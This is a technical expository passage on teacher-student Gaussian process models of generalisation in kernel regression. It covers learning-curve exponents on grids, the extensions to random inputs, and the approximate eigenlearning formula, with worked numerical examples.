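# Teacher-student Gaussian process models of generalisation and their limits

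## Gaussian process teachers, kernel students and learning curves

In the theory of machine learning, a teacher-student model is an artificial learning problem with a known answer. It consists of two procedures, both of them formulas here. The teacher generates a target function, and the student receives the target's values at n inputs and predicts its values at other inputs. Because the theorist chose the teacher, they can calculate the student's error, which they could only measure on real data.

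In the Gaussian process version, the teacher is a probability distribution over functions and the target is one random draw from it. The student is a kernel method, a kind of regression that predicts from the similarity between new and old inputs. The main quantity is the rate at which the student's error falls as n grows. For real systems, this rate has been measured but has little theory behind it. The errors of deep networks often fall roughly as a power of n, and *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2020) lists exponents measured by others: 0.3 to 0.36 for machine translation with a model of fixed size, 0.06 to 0.09 for language modelling, and 0.3 to 0.5 for image classification. In a kernel teacher-student model, one can derive such an exponent. How far the derivation applies to networks depends on assumptions that recur throughout this work: the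 kernels are positive definite, the inputs spread regularly over their space, and the student's kernel matches the teacher's.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. One can picture a draw as a long vector sampled from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, with one entry for each point on a fine grid of inputs along a line. Plotted against the grid, the vector looks like a curve. The mean at each input and the covariance of the values at each pair of inputs determine the whole distribution. Theorists in this area usually set the mean to zero.

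The covariance between f(x) and f(x') is the kernel, K(x, x'). *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) informally describes a kernel as a function that takes two inputs and outputs their similarity. The two descriptions agree because when K(x, x') is large, f(x) is a good guide to f(x').

Not every symmetric function of two inputs can do this job. Suppose K(x, x) = K(x', x') = 1 and K(x, x') = 2. The variance of f(x) − f(x') would then be 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, which is impossible. To exclude such cases, take any set of distinct inputs, arrange the kernel's values on all pairs in a square matrix, and look at the eigenvalues. If they are always positive, the kernel is positive definite. If zeros can also occur, it is positive semi-definite. (Kanagawa and colleagues, like many mathematicians, use "positive definite" for both.)

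The kernel K(x, x') = x x' on the line is positive semi-definite but not positive definite. Its draws are straight lines through the origin with a random slope, so the value at any one point other than the origin determines all the others, and a student with this kernel can only fit such lines. With a positive-definite kernel, no number of known values makes the value at a new point certain, and the student can fit any labels.

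Two common kernels are the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x'|/ℓ), and the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x'|²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ sets the distance over which the function's values stay correlated. Because the Laplace kernel has a kink at zero distance, functions drawn from a Laplace process are continuous but have no derivative. The Gaussian kernel is smooth there, and functions drawn from its process have infinitely many derivatives. The Matérn kernels cover the range between the two, with a smoothness parameter ν that equals 1/2 for the Laplace kernel and tends to infinity in the Gaussian limit.

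The Fourier transform, which splits a function into frequencies, lets us compare the smoothness of all these kernels. Suppose that at high frequency the transform of the teacher's kernel falls as frequency to the power −α_T, and that of the student's kernel as frequency to the power −α_S. A larger α means a smoother kernel. In d input dimensions a Matérn kernel has α = 2ν + d, so the Laplace kernel (ν = 1/2) has α = d + 1. The Gaussian kernel's transform falls faster than any power, so its α is infinite by convention.

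### The student's formula

Write K_T for the teacher's kernel and K_S for the student's. The student has inputs x_1, …, x_n and labels y_1, …, y_n, which are the target's values there, perhaps with added noise. Its prediction at a new input x is

f_S(x) = k_S(x)ᵀ (K_S + σ²I)⁻¹ y.

Here y is the column of labels, and k_S(x) is the column of similarities K_S(x_i, x). K_S without arguments is the n-by-n kernel matrix, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the ridge. The prediction is a weighted sum of the labels. The inverse matrix corrects the weights for similar training inputs, so that ten near-copies of one input do not count ten times.

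Statisticians reach this formula by two routes. The first is kernel ridge regression, which needs one more definition. Every kernel has its own set of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. It contains all finite weighted sums Σ a_j K_S(·, z_j), with centres z_j anywhere in the input space, together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σ a_i a_j K_S(z_i, z_j), over all pairs i and j. For kernels such as the Matérn family the norm measures roughness, and it penalises high frequencies most. Kernel ridge regression picks the function in the RKHS that minimises

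Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + σ²‖f‖².

The search is over infinitely many functions, but the best one is determined by n coefficients. Any candidate function can be split into a linear combination of K_S(·, x_1), …, K_S(·, x_n) and a part orthogonal to all of these. The orthogonal part is zero at every training input, so it adds to the norm without changing the fit, and the best candidate has none. The best candidate therefore has the form f = Σ a_j K_S(·, x_j), and the objective becomes |y − K_S a|² + σ² aᵀK_S a. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = (K_S + σ²I)⁻¹ y, which is the formula above.

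The second route is Bayesian. Take a Gaussian process with kernel K_S as the prior, meaning the distribution over targets before any data, and assume that each label is the target's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The labels then have covariance matrix K_S + σ²I, and their covariances with f(x) form the column k_S(x). If w holds the weights on the labels, the guess wᵀy misses f(x) by an expected squared error of

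K_S(x, x) − 2wᵀk_S(x) + wᵀ(K_S + σ²I)w.

The minimum is at w = (K_S + σ²I)⁻¹ k_S(x). For Gaussian variables, the best linear guess is also the conditional mean. So the posterior mean, the average of f(x) given the data, equals the kernel ridge prediction for every dataset and every x.

Kanagawa and colleagues credit this equivalence to Kimeldorf and Wahba (1970) and explain it geometrically. Both methods project the unknown value f(x) onto the space that the data span, and the two Hilbert spaces involved are isometric. The cost above sums the squared errors. If they are averaged instead, the penalty must be σ²/n to give the same predictor.

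The ridge is therefore both the strength of a penalty and the noise variance that the student's model assumes. As it tends to zero, the student becomes "ridgeless" and fits every label exactly. The matrix K_S must then be invertible, which positive definiteness guarantees.

The Bayesian route also supplies a variance,

V_S(x) = K_S(x, x) − k_S(x)ᵀ(K_S + σ²I)⁻¹ k_S(x),

which is the expected squared error at x if the student's model is true. The labels do not appear in it. If the kernel is wrong, the formula returns the same variance however badly the labels disagree with the model. A student has a matched prior when its kernel and its noise level are the teacher's own. Otherwise its prior is mismatched.

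### Learning curves and what they average over

The test error is the expected squared difference between prediction and target at a fresh input from the same distribution as the training inputs. The learning curve is the average test error as a function of the number of training inputs, n. When it falls as n^(−β), halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, which is four times as much for β = 1/2 and about a thousand times as much for β = 0.1.

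The word "average" hides some choices, and authors make them differently. The typical case averages over draws of the teacher. With a Gaussian process teacher this average has a closed form. Fix the training inputs, let w = (K_S + σ²I)⁻¹ k_S(x) be the student's weights, and let σ_T² be the variance of the teacher's noise. The expected squared error at x is

K_T(x, x) − 2wᵀk_T(x) + wᵀ(K_T + σ_T²I)w.

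The student's kernel affects the expected generalisation error only through the weights, and the other terms in the formula depend only on the teacher. Evaluating the formula does not require generating any labels.

The formula still depends on where the n training inputs fell, so a learning curve for random inputs needs a further average over training sets. This average is hard to calculate because the inputs appear inside an inverse matrix. In *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, Sollich calls an exact calculation difficult for this reason and uses an approximation. Spigler and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by placing the inputs on a regular lattice, which leaves one training set for each n, so they average only over the teacher and the test point. With real data, such as a dataset of labelled images, there is only one target, so a researcher can average over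 random training subsets (Spigler and colleagues use 400 runs) but not over teachers. A calculation for the typical teacher therefore applies to that dataset only if its target behaves like a typical draw.

The worst-case error is the largest error over all targets in some class. Much of the theory of kernel regression proves bounds on this error, and the bounds depend heavily on the choice of class. According to Spigler and colleagues, if one assumes only that the target is Lipschitz (its slope never exceeds some bound), the best guarantee is β = 1/d. In 20 dimensions, halving the error would then take about a million times as much data. If one assumes instead that the target lies in the student's RKHS, guarantees such as β = 1/2 hold in any dimension. They consider the second assumption very strong, since it requires the target to be smoother as d grows, and they use Gaussian process teachers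 to study cases between the two assumptions.

### One observed point

A case with one training point shows how these quantities differ. The teacher has kernel exp(−|x − x'|) and no noise. The student observes one label, y = f(x_1), where x_1 is at distance 0.5 from the test input x. Each value f(x) has variance 1, so always predicting zero would give an expected squared error of 1.

With n = 1 and a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance, the kernel matrix is the number 1 and the ridgeless prediction is simply wy, with w = K_S(x_1, x). The error formula becomes

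1 − 2w e^(−0.5) + w² = (1 − e^(−1)) + (w − e^(−0.5))².

The matched student uses w = e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so the second bracket vanishes and the error is 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63, the lowest any weight can achieve. A student with a length scale of 2 has K_S = exp(−|x − x'|/2) and puts a weight of e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78 on the label. The squared gap between 0.78 and 0.61 adds 0.03, which raises the error to 0.66, but the student's own variance formula gives only 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39. If the student's length scale is too short, the formula overestimates the error instead.

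| Student's length scale | Weight on the label | True expected error | Error by the student's own formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (matched) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The wrong length scale barely hurts the prediction but badly distorts the variance. Sollich separates the actual prediction error from the error given by the student's variance, and the two coincide only for a matched student. Mismatch can still harm accuracy, because a single point cannot show how fast the error falls with n, and for large n a mismatched kernel can change the learning-curve exponent β.

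Kanagawa and colleagues prove that for any predictor that is a weighted sum of noiseless labels, the root-mean-square error at x over functions drawn from a Gaussian process equals the largest error at x over functions with norm at most 1 in that process's RKHS. The matched student's worst-case error at this test input over those functions is therefore √0.63, or about 0.80.

The theorem equates typical and worst-case error at each test input separately, not over the whole learning curve. A worst-case learning curve uses a single function for all test inputs, and the function with the largest error at one input generally doesn't have the largest error at others. The worst-case curve over that unit ball therefore never lies above the Gaussian process average. Spigler and colleagues report the opposite ordering, with typical error falling faster than worst-case error, but they use a different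 class of targets, whose coefficients in the kernel's eigenfunctions must decay at some minimum rate. Whether typical targets are easier than the worst ones therefore depends on the class of functions considered.

### Modes, and why a draw lies outside its own RKHS

Those eigenfunctions are the natural coordinates for the whole problem. Suppose the inputs have probability density p. The modes of a kernel are the functions φ_i that keep their shape when one averages them against the kernel:

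∫ K(x, x') φ_i(x') p(x') dx' = λ_i φ_i(x).

We rank the modes by eigenvalue, λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ …, and scale each to have mean square 1 under p. Different modes are uncorrelated, and the kernel is the sum of λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x') over all i. Kanagawa and colleagues work through periodic kernels on [0, 1] with uniform inputs, where the modes are a constant followed by sine and cosine waves of rising frequency. Their eigenvalues fall as i^(−2s), where s is the number of derivatives that functions in the RKHS have.

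The modes depend on both the kernel and the input distribution. When the student's and teacher's kernels have the same modes, as Sollich assumes, the learning problem reduces to two sets of eigenvalues and two noise levels.

Any target has an expansion f = Σ v_i φ_i in the modes. If f is drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel K, the coefficients v_i are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance λ_i. The squared norm of f in the RKHS of K is Σ v_i²/λ_i. Each term has expected value 1, so the first m terms add up to m on average. With infinitely many modes the sum diverges, so f has infinite norm in the RKHS of K.

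Kanagawa and colleagues caution that this argument is only a heuristic, because the expansion converges in a weaker sense than the RKHS norm requires. The conclusion is still a classical theorem, and Karvonen and K. (2026) state it in *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*. A draw belongs to the RKHS with probability zero whenever the RKHS is infinite-dimensional.

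Draws from a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel fall outside the kernel's RKHS because they are less smooth. Functions in the RKHS have about ν + d/2 square-integrable derivatives, counting fractional ones, while draws have just under ν. This gap of d/2 widens with dimension. For the Laplace kernel in ten dimensions, functions in the RKHS have 5.5 derivatives and draws have just under 0.5. Draws from a Gaussian-kernel process lie much closer to their RKHS. Raising every kernel eigenvalue to a power just below 1 gives a slightly larger space that contains them.

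Such an enlargement is not always possible. *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space?* (2024) reports that no larger RKHS contains the draws of the Wiener process, the standard model of Brownian motion. Draws from the Laplace teacher on a line, used in the example above, are just as rough locally.

Many guarantees for kernel regression depend on the norm of the target, ‖f‖. In the noiseless case, for example, the error at x is at most ‖f‖ times the square root of V_S(x). When the target is a Gaussian process draw and the student's kernel matches the teacher's, ‖f‖ is infinite, so the bound gives no information. For the same reason, the guarantee of β = 1/2 for targets in the RKHS does not apply.

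The student can still learn targets outside its RKHS, because its predictions, which always lie inside the RKHS, can approximate them. Kanagawa and colleagues show that for a target with the same finite smoothness as draws from the Gaussian process, kernel ridge regression with penalty σ²/n converges at the best possible rate. But calculating that rate requires using the target's actual roughness.

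### Where the setup came from

The student's predictor predates machine learning. Geostatisticians developed it under the name kriging to estimate quantities such as the grade of an ore between drill holes, and Spigler and colleagues build their lattice result on that literature. The emphasis on typical behaviour owes much to the statistical physics of learning. Physicists average over the disorder in a material to find how a typical sample behaves, and they similarly averaged over training data generated by a teacher. Sollich took up Gaussian processes when there was some excitement about them as an alternative to feedforward neural networks. Most existing learning curves assumed that the student matched its teacher exactly, which he thought unlikely in practice. He noted an exception in the work of Malzahn and Opper, whose statistical-physics method gave approximate curves for any fixed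 target.

Before training, a neural network's output is a sum of random contributions from its hidden units. With suitably scaled weights, this sum becomes Gaussian as the layers grow infinitely wide, so an infinitely wide network at initialisation is a draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture. In the "lazy" training regime, each parameter moves so little that the output changes linearly with the parameters, and gradient descent on the squared error performs kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, defines the NTK as the kernel that describes how infinitely wide networks train, and uses this limit to calculate how convolutional networks generalise. The correspondence does not cover networks in the "feature" regime, whose internal representations change with the data. Even in the lazy regime, the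 NTK generally differs from the kernel at initialisation, so a wide network that learns from a random network of the same architecture is a mismatched student.

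## Exact results for inputs on a regular grid

Spigler and colleagues measured exponents on image datasets and found that existing theory did not explain them. They then proved an exact formula for the exponent β, assuming noiseless labels, a ridgeless student and training inputs idealised as a regular grid. The formula depends only on the input dimension d and the powers α_T and α_S at which the Fourier transforms of the teacher's and student's kernels decay, and not on the kernels' length scales.

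### The theorem

The inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube of side L whose opposite faces are joined, so that every function on the cube is periodic. The n training inputs form a grid that fills the cube, with spacing δ = L n^(−1/d). Both kernels are positive definite and isotropic, which means that their values depend only on the distance between two inputs. The teacher draws a target, the student fits it exactly at the grid points, and the test input falls anywhere in the cube with equal probability. The squared error, averaged over targets and test inputs, then falls as n^(−β) with

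β = min(α_T − d, 2α_S)/d.

The formula also covers Gaussian kernels, with α = ∞. The teacher's variance at a point is finite only if α_T > d, so β is always positive.

Parts of this were already known in the kriging literature. The statistician Michael Stein had derived similar results for predicting the value at the one missing site of a grid. Spigler and colleagues gave a different derivation and averaged the error over all test positions.

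### The derivation

Any periodic function on the cube is a sum of waves. Waves of frequency w and w + 2πm/δ, where m is any list of d integers, have the same value at every grid point and are called aliases. For example, with ten equally spaced inputs on a circle of circumference 1, cos(2πx), cos(18πx) and cos(22πx) agree at all ten inputs.

Only n waves can therefore be distinguished by their values on a grid of n points. The natural choice is the n slowest, whose frequencies lie between −π/δ and π/δ in every coordinate. The limit π/δ grows as n^(1/d). Each of these slow waves has infinitely many faster aliases, which take the same values at the grid points.

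The grid also makes the student's formula easy to evaluate. On a periodic grid, each entry of the kernel matrix depends only on the step from one input to the other, so the sampled waves are the matrix's eigenvectors. Inverting the matrix reduces to n separate divisions. The labels supply one number for each family, namely the sum of the target's amplitudes over all its members. The student's formula divides this sum among the members in proportion to S(w), the Fourier transform of the student's kernel. Member j of the family receives the share

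s_j = S(w_j) / Σ_k S(w_k).

The shares add up to 1, and so the student reproduces every label.

On the teacher's side, the amplitudes of the target are independent Gaussian variables, apart from the pairing of w with −w that keeps the function real. The variance at frequency w is proportional to T(w), the Fourier transform of the teacher's kernel. Up to a constant, the expected squared error from one family is therefore

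Σ_j T(w_j) [ (1 − s_j)² + Σ_{k≠j} s_k² ].

In the bracket, (1 − s_j)² comes from the part of wave j that the prediction loses, and the s_k² terms come from the false waves that appear in its place.

On a fine grid the slowest wave in each family receives almost the whole share, so for a fast wave s_j is close to 0 and the bracket is close to 2. Each fast wave contributes to the error twice, because the prediction omits it and also adds its amplitude to the slow alias. Fast waves have frequencies of order 1/δ or more, where T is of order δ^(α_T). There are n families, and n is proportional to δ^(−d), so the fast waves contribute a total error of order δ^(α_T − d). Since δ is proportional to n^(−1/d), this equals n^(−(α_T − d)/d) in order of magnitude.

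Slow waves contribute error because the student assigns a small part of each one, of order δ^(α_S)/S(w), to its aliases. This leakage adds a squared error of order δ^(2α_S) T(w)/S(w)² at each slow frequency, and the total is the sum over these frequencies. At high frequency T(w)/S(w)² scales as |w|^(2α_S − α_T). If α_T − d is larger than 2α_S, the sum converges and the total is of order δ^(2α_S). If it is smaller, the frequencies near 1/δ dominate the sum, and the total is again of order δ^(α_T − d). The larger error determines the learning curve, which is why the formula contains a minimum.

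The division by S(w)² also shows where positive definiteness enters: the student's transform must not be zero at any frequency.

Suppose the target is cos(2πx) on the circle of circumference 1, and the student has a Laplace kernel of length scale 1, made periodic by summing its shifted copies. With ten grid points, 96.7% of the amplitude in the student's prediction is on the correct wave and 3.3% leaks onto the aliases. With twenty points the leaked part is 0.84%, about four times smaller, as expected because α_S = 2 in one dimension and the spacing has halved. The squared error falls by a factor of about 16, or 2⁴, which agrees with 2α_S/d = 4.

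When leakage is not the bottleneck, the theorem has a simple reading. The student recovers about n of the target's waves, those with frequency below about n^(1/d), and the error is the total power of the rest:

Σ_{|w| > n^(1/d)} |w|^(−α_T), which is of order n^(−(α_T − d)/d).

For uniform inputs on the periodic cube, the waves are the student's modes, and the low-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the theorem is an exact case of spectral bias.

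### What the formula gives

Here are the exponents for some common pairs of kernels, with their values in ten dimensions.

| Teacher | Student | β | β for d = 10 | Data needed to halve the error, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | 1/d | 0.1 | 1,024 times as much |
| Laplace | Gaussian | 1/d | 0.1 | 1,024 times as much |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | Laplace | 3/d | 0.3 | 10 times as much |
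| Gaussian | Laplace | 2(1 + 1/d) | 2.2 | 1.4 times as much |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | faster than any power | – | – |

The top two rows have the same exponent, although one student matches its teacher and the other is infinitely smoother. On a grid, a student that is too smooth does not worsen the exponent, and one that is too rough does so only if it is much too rough. Leakage limits the student only when ν_T > 2ν_S + d, where ν is the Matérn smoothness parameter and α = 2ν + d. For a Laplace student in ten dimensions, the teacher's ν would have to exceed 11.

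This result explains how different kernels can have the same learning-curve exponent on the same task. If neither student is limited by leakage, both have β = (α_T − d)/d, which is also the exponent of the matched student. No student can do better on average, because the matched student has the smallest possible expected error.

The theorem does not give how large n must be before the power law holds. In high dimension this can be a serious restriction, as the simulations below show.

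### The curse of dimensionality

For a Matérn teacher, β = 2ν/d when leakage does not limit the student, where ν counts the target's derivatives and d is the dimension. To keep β at 1/2, the target needs 2.5 derivatives in 10 dimensions and 25 in 100 dimensions.

For isotropic kernels at any fixed smoothness, β goes to zero as d grows, which is the curse of dimensionality. Spigler and colleagues consider it very restrictive to assume that the target has on the order of d derivatives when d is large.

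The same calculation shows how smooth the target must be under the RKHS assumption. Draws from the teacher lie in the student's RKHS only if α_T > α_S + d, and the student's kernel is finite at zero distance only if α_S > d. Together these conditions give α_T > 2d, so the target has more than d/2 derivatives, and the theorem gives β > 1 in every dimension.

Spigler, Paccolat and colleagues report in *Kernel Methods and the Curse of Dimensionality* that the exponent for kernel regression stays the same however few of the d coordinates the target depends on. On a grid, this is because the n points take only n^(1/d) different values along each coordinate, so even a target that varies along one axis is sampled at only n^(1/d) places, and an isotropic kernel cannot ignore the other axes. Kernels with a different structure can do better. For example, Favero finds that convolutional networks of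 infinite width avoid the curse of dimensionality when the target is local.

### How much depends on the grid

Machine-learning data is rarely collected on a grid. In ten dimensions, a grid with two points per side has 1,024 points, and one with ten per side has ten billion. It therefore matters whether the formula also holds for random inputs.

In the proof, the grid makes waves the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and ensures that each wave can be confused only with its own aliases, whereas on irregular inputs every wave can overlap with every other. The grid also removes the average over training sets. The periodic cube helps because it has no edges at which the student must extrapolate.

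Some of these results extend beyond grids. Stein (1993) showed, in *A simple condition for asymptotic optimality of linear predictions of random fields*, that a student with the wrong Fourier transform makes asymptotically optimal predictions as observations become dense in a bounded region, provided the ratio of the true transform to the student's tends to a positive constant at high frequency. A Laplace student with the wrong length scale meets this condition when the teacher is also a Laplace process, so the small loss of accuracy in the previous section's one-point example vanishes, in relative terms, as the data become dense. Only the high-frequency tail matters in the limit, as in the theorem.

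Stein (1999), in *Predicting random fields with increasing dense observations*, bounded the share of the optimal predictor's error that comes from a given set of frequencies. For observations on an infinite lattice in any dimension, this bound goes to zero as the spacing shrinks, faster for smoother processes. Under certain conditions, he proved a similar result for one-dimensional processes on a finite interval with unevenly spaced observations. From these bounds he derived rates at which a student with the wrong transform approaches optimality, provided the ratio of its transform to the teacher's tends to 1 at high frequency.

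Spigler and colleagues state that one can prove their formula for random inputs in one dimension by following Stein's results, but that higher dimensions are much harder. However, Stein's rates apply to students whose tail matches the teacher's. They give little information about students with a different power α_S, which is the case where random inputs cause problems.

### Simulations with random inputs

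Spigler and colleagues used simulations in place of a general proof. They drew training inputs uniformly at random on the unit hypersphere, for several dimensions and sample sizes, and trained a Laplace student on targets from either a Laplace or a Gaussian teacher. Both kernels had a length scale equal to d. The team fitted power laws to the error curves from n = 700 upwards and tracked how the estimated exponent changed with training set size.

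At large n the errors fell as powers of n, and the exponents moved towards the grid predictions, 1/d and 2(1 + 1/d), as n grew. With a length scale of 10 in every dimension, the curves appeared to approach the same limit more slowly. At any particular n in the simulations, the measured exponent could still differ visibly from the predicted one.

Three further tests used other kernels:

- With a Laplace teacher and a Gaussian student in six dimensions, the error followed the predicted power, 1/6.
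- With Gaussian kernels for both in six dimensions, the error fell faster than any power of n. Its logarithm decreased linearly in n^(1/3).
- With Matérn teachers and a Laplace student on a circle, the formula predicts β = min(2ν, 4), and the simulated curves agreed with it.

The circle is the most informative of these cases because its formula for β has a corner at ν = 2. Smoother targets should be easier to learn up to that point, but beyond it leakage should keep β at 4.

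### The nearest-neighbour argument

Spigler and colleagues give an informal reason to expect random inputs to behave like a grid. A kernel student interpolates between nearby training points, so its error depends on the smoothness of the target and the distance from a test input to its nearest training input. If this distance shrinks at the same rate for random inputs as on a grid, β should be the same.

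For a Laplace teacher, the expected squared difference between two target values at distance r is 2(1 − e^(−r/ℓ)), which is about 2r/ℓ when r is small. Copying the label of the nearest training point therefore gives an error proportional to the distance to that point, which on a grid is of order n^(−1/d). This matches the theorem's exponent, so kernel regression improves on copying only by a constant factor. For smoother teachers, the kernel student has more than a constant-factor advantage because it can use the target's higher derivatives, while copying can never do better than β = 2/d.

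For training inputs drawn uniformly at random, the chance that none lies within distance r of a test input is about exp(−c n r^d) for a constant c. The typical distance to the nearest training input is therefore again of order n^(−1/d). Krieg and Sonnleitner (2020), in *Random points are optimal for the approximation of Sobolev functions*, proved a precise version for uniform random points in a bounded convex region. The average distance to the nearest point, or the average of any fixed power of it, scales exactly as it does for the best possible arrangement of points. Only the largest distance to the nearest point is greater, by a factor of order (log n)^(1/d).

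Spigler and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour distances on hyperspheres and found that it took more points for the distance to follow n^(−1/d) when d was larger. They fitted this scaling only from about n = 6,000. One would therefore expect the exponents to converge slowly with n in high dimension.

Independent work also supports the claim that prediction is local. *The screening effect in Kriging* (Stein, 2002) describes a pattern that practitioners had often observed, in which the best predictor based on the nearest observations does nearly as well as the best predictor based on all of them. This pattern concerns optimal predictors, however, and a mismatched student may combine its nearby points poorly even when they are close enough for accurate prediction.

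### Proofs for random inputs

Several results from 2019 onwards extend much of the formula to random inputs in higher dimension, but no single theorem extends all of it. How much these results cover depends on whether the student is rougher or smoother than the teacher.

When a Laplace student has the same smoothness as the teacher (α_S = α_T), the nearest-neighbour calculation almost proves the result. The matched student is optimal, so it does at least as well as copying the nearest label. Krieg and Sonnleitner's results on nearest-neighbour distances then imply that its error is at most of order n^(−1/d) for uniform random inputs.

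The matching lower bound and the extension to other smoothness come from Tuo and Wang's *Kriging Prediction with Isotropic Matérn Correlations* (2019). They studied noiseless Gaussian process teachers with Matérn-type kernels in any dimension, with training inputs at arbitrary positions in a region with a reasonable boundary. They proved that no arrangement of n inputs gives a root-mean-square error below order n^(−ν_T/d). For a student with ν_S = ν_T, the error is at most of order h^(ν_T), where h is the radius of the largest hole between inputs. For uniform random inputs, h is of order (log n/n)^(1/d), so the squared upper and lower bounds agree on β = 2ν_T/d = (α_T − d)/d, up to a power of log n. The grid exponent therefore holds for uniform random inputs in every dimension when the smoothness matches, and the periodic cube is not needed.

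For students rougher than the teacher, α_S < α_T, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) gave a proof by a different approach in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*. They analysed random inputs in fixed dimension and a fixed target whose coefficients in the student's modes fall as a power of their rank, as the coefficients of a Gaussian process draw do on average. In the notation used here, their ridgeless results depend on α_T as follows.

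| Range of α_T | Result for random inputs, ridgeless student |
|---|---|
| α_S < α_T < α_S + d | an upper bound weaker than the grid formula |
| α_S + d ≤ α_T ≤ 2α_S + d | β = (α_T − d)/d, with matching upper and lower bounds |
| α_T > 2α_S + d | error at most of order n^(−2α_S/d), the grid's leakage term |

The teacher's draws begin to lie in the student's RKHS at the boundary α_T = α_S + d, and rougher targets are harder to handle in the proof. Giving the student a small ridge closes the gap. When σ² shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − α_S/d), the upper bound of Cheng and colleagues equals the full grid formula for all α_T > α_S. This ridge is of the order of n times the student's n-th eigenvalue, which is just large enough to stabilise the inverse of the kernel matrix.

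The unsettled case is a student smoother than the teacher. Tuo and Wang prove that the grid exponent holds for any finite ν_S ≥ ν_T if the inputs are evenly spread, meaning that the size of the largest hole is comparable to the distance between the closest pair of inputs. Grids and many irregular designs satisfy this condition. With noisy labels, Wang and Jing (2021), in *Gaussian process regression*, obtain the slower exponent (α_T − d)/α_T for evenly spread inputs, and again a student that is too smooth does not worsen the exponent.

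Random inputs are not evenly spread in this sense. Among n random points there are about n²/2 pairs, so the closest pair is separated by a distance of order n^(−2/d), far below the typical spacing of n^(−1/d). The nearest-neighbour argument does not account for these pairs because it involves only the distance from test inputs to training inputs. A rough target can take quite different values at two nearly coincident points. A very smooth student that fits both must have a steep slope between them, and it continues that slope into the surrounding gap.

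Tuo and Wang tested this on the interval from 0 to 1, with 20 to 150 training points and 100 target functions drawn at each size. They recorded the largest error over 200 test points rather than the mean squared error. For a teacher with ν = 1.1, theory predicts that the largest error falls as n^(−1.1) on a grid, up to a logarithmic factor.

| Student's ν | Measured power, grid | Measured power, random inputs |
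|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 2.8 | 1.10 | 0.17 |

With the smoother student, the error on random inputs hardly fell. This does not refute the conjecture of Spigler and colleagues, whose infinitely smooth Gaussian student followed the predicted power on random inputs in six dimensions. They averaged the squared error, so a few bad gaps mattered less, and they worked on a sphere, which has no boundary. Close pairs also cause much less trouble in six dimensions than in one. But Tuo and Wang's bound for random inputs guarantees convergence only when ν_S < 2ν_T, a condition no Gaussian student meets. For such students, applying the grid formula to random inputs rests on simulation, and the theorem's tolerance of over-smooth students is the part most in doubt when inputs are random.

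## Approximate theory for randomly drawn inputs

The exact calculation in the previous section depends on the grid, and for random inputs nobody has found an exact expression for the average error over training sets. But an approximate formula predicts the whole learning curve for any kernel and input distribution, including the constants that the grid theorem leaves out. Researchers have derived it in at least four ways.

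### The formula

The inputs to the formula are the eigenvalues λ_i of the student's kernel, the target's coefficients v_i in the student's modes, the ridge σ² and the variance σ_T² of the teacher's noise. The first step is to find the positive number κ that solves

n = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + σ²/κ.

The right-hand side falls steadily as κ grows, so there is only one solution. Each mode then has a learned fraction

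L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ),

which is close to 1 when λ_i is much larger than κ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. If E is the average test error, measured against the noiseless target, the formula says

E + σ_T² = [n/(n − Σ L_i²)] × [Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ_T²].

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives this form. For a Gaussian process teacher, v_i² stands for its average over draws of the teacher.

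The equation for κ divides n units, one per training example, among the modes and the ridge. Mode i receives L_i, which is never more than 1, and the ridge receives σ²/κ. Raising one eigenvalue increases that mode's share and reduces the others. In the second formula, the sum in the right-hand bracket is the part of the target that the student misses on average. Noise enters in the same way as target weight on a mode with L_i = 0. The multiplier in front is always greater than 1 and accounts for how much predictions vary across training sets.

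### Ten examples

This example uses λ_i = 1/i², ten training examples, no ridge and no noise. The sum in the first equation has a closed form, which gives κ = π²/(2n + 1)² apart from a negligible correction, or about 0.022 for n = 10. The multiplier is 4n/(2n + 1), or about 1.9. The last column of the table gives the predicted error when the target consists only of that row's mode, with v_i = 1. A student that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.

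| Mode | Eigenvalue | Learned fraction | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 64% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 31% | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 10% | 1.54 |

The first ten modes take only 6.2 of the ten units, and the other 3.8 are spread thinly over the infinitely many remaining modes. For mode 20, the student does worse than if it had predicted zero, because it attributes part of the data to slower modes. Simon and colleagues show that such errors can rise from the first training example. Without a ridge, this happens for every mode whose eigenvalue is less than Σ λ_j²/(2 Σ λ_j), which is about 0.33 here.

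An eleventh example adds one unit to the budget, which is divided among the modes in proportion to L_i(1 − L_i). Mode 1 is almost fully learned and gets 0.4% of the unit. Modes 6 and 7 are about half learned and get the largest shares, nearly 5% each.

If the target is drawn from the matched teacher, so that v_i² averages 1/i², the formula reduces to E = nκ, which is 0.22 here. The target's total variance is π²/6, or about 1.64, so ten examples remove about 86% of it.

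### Adding one example at a time

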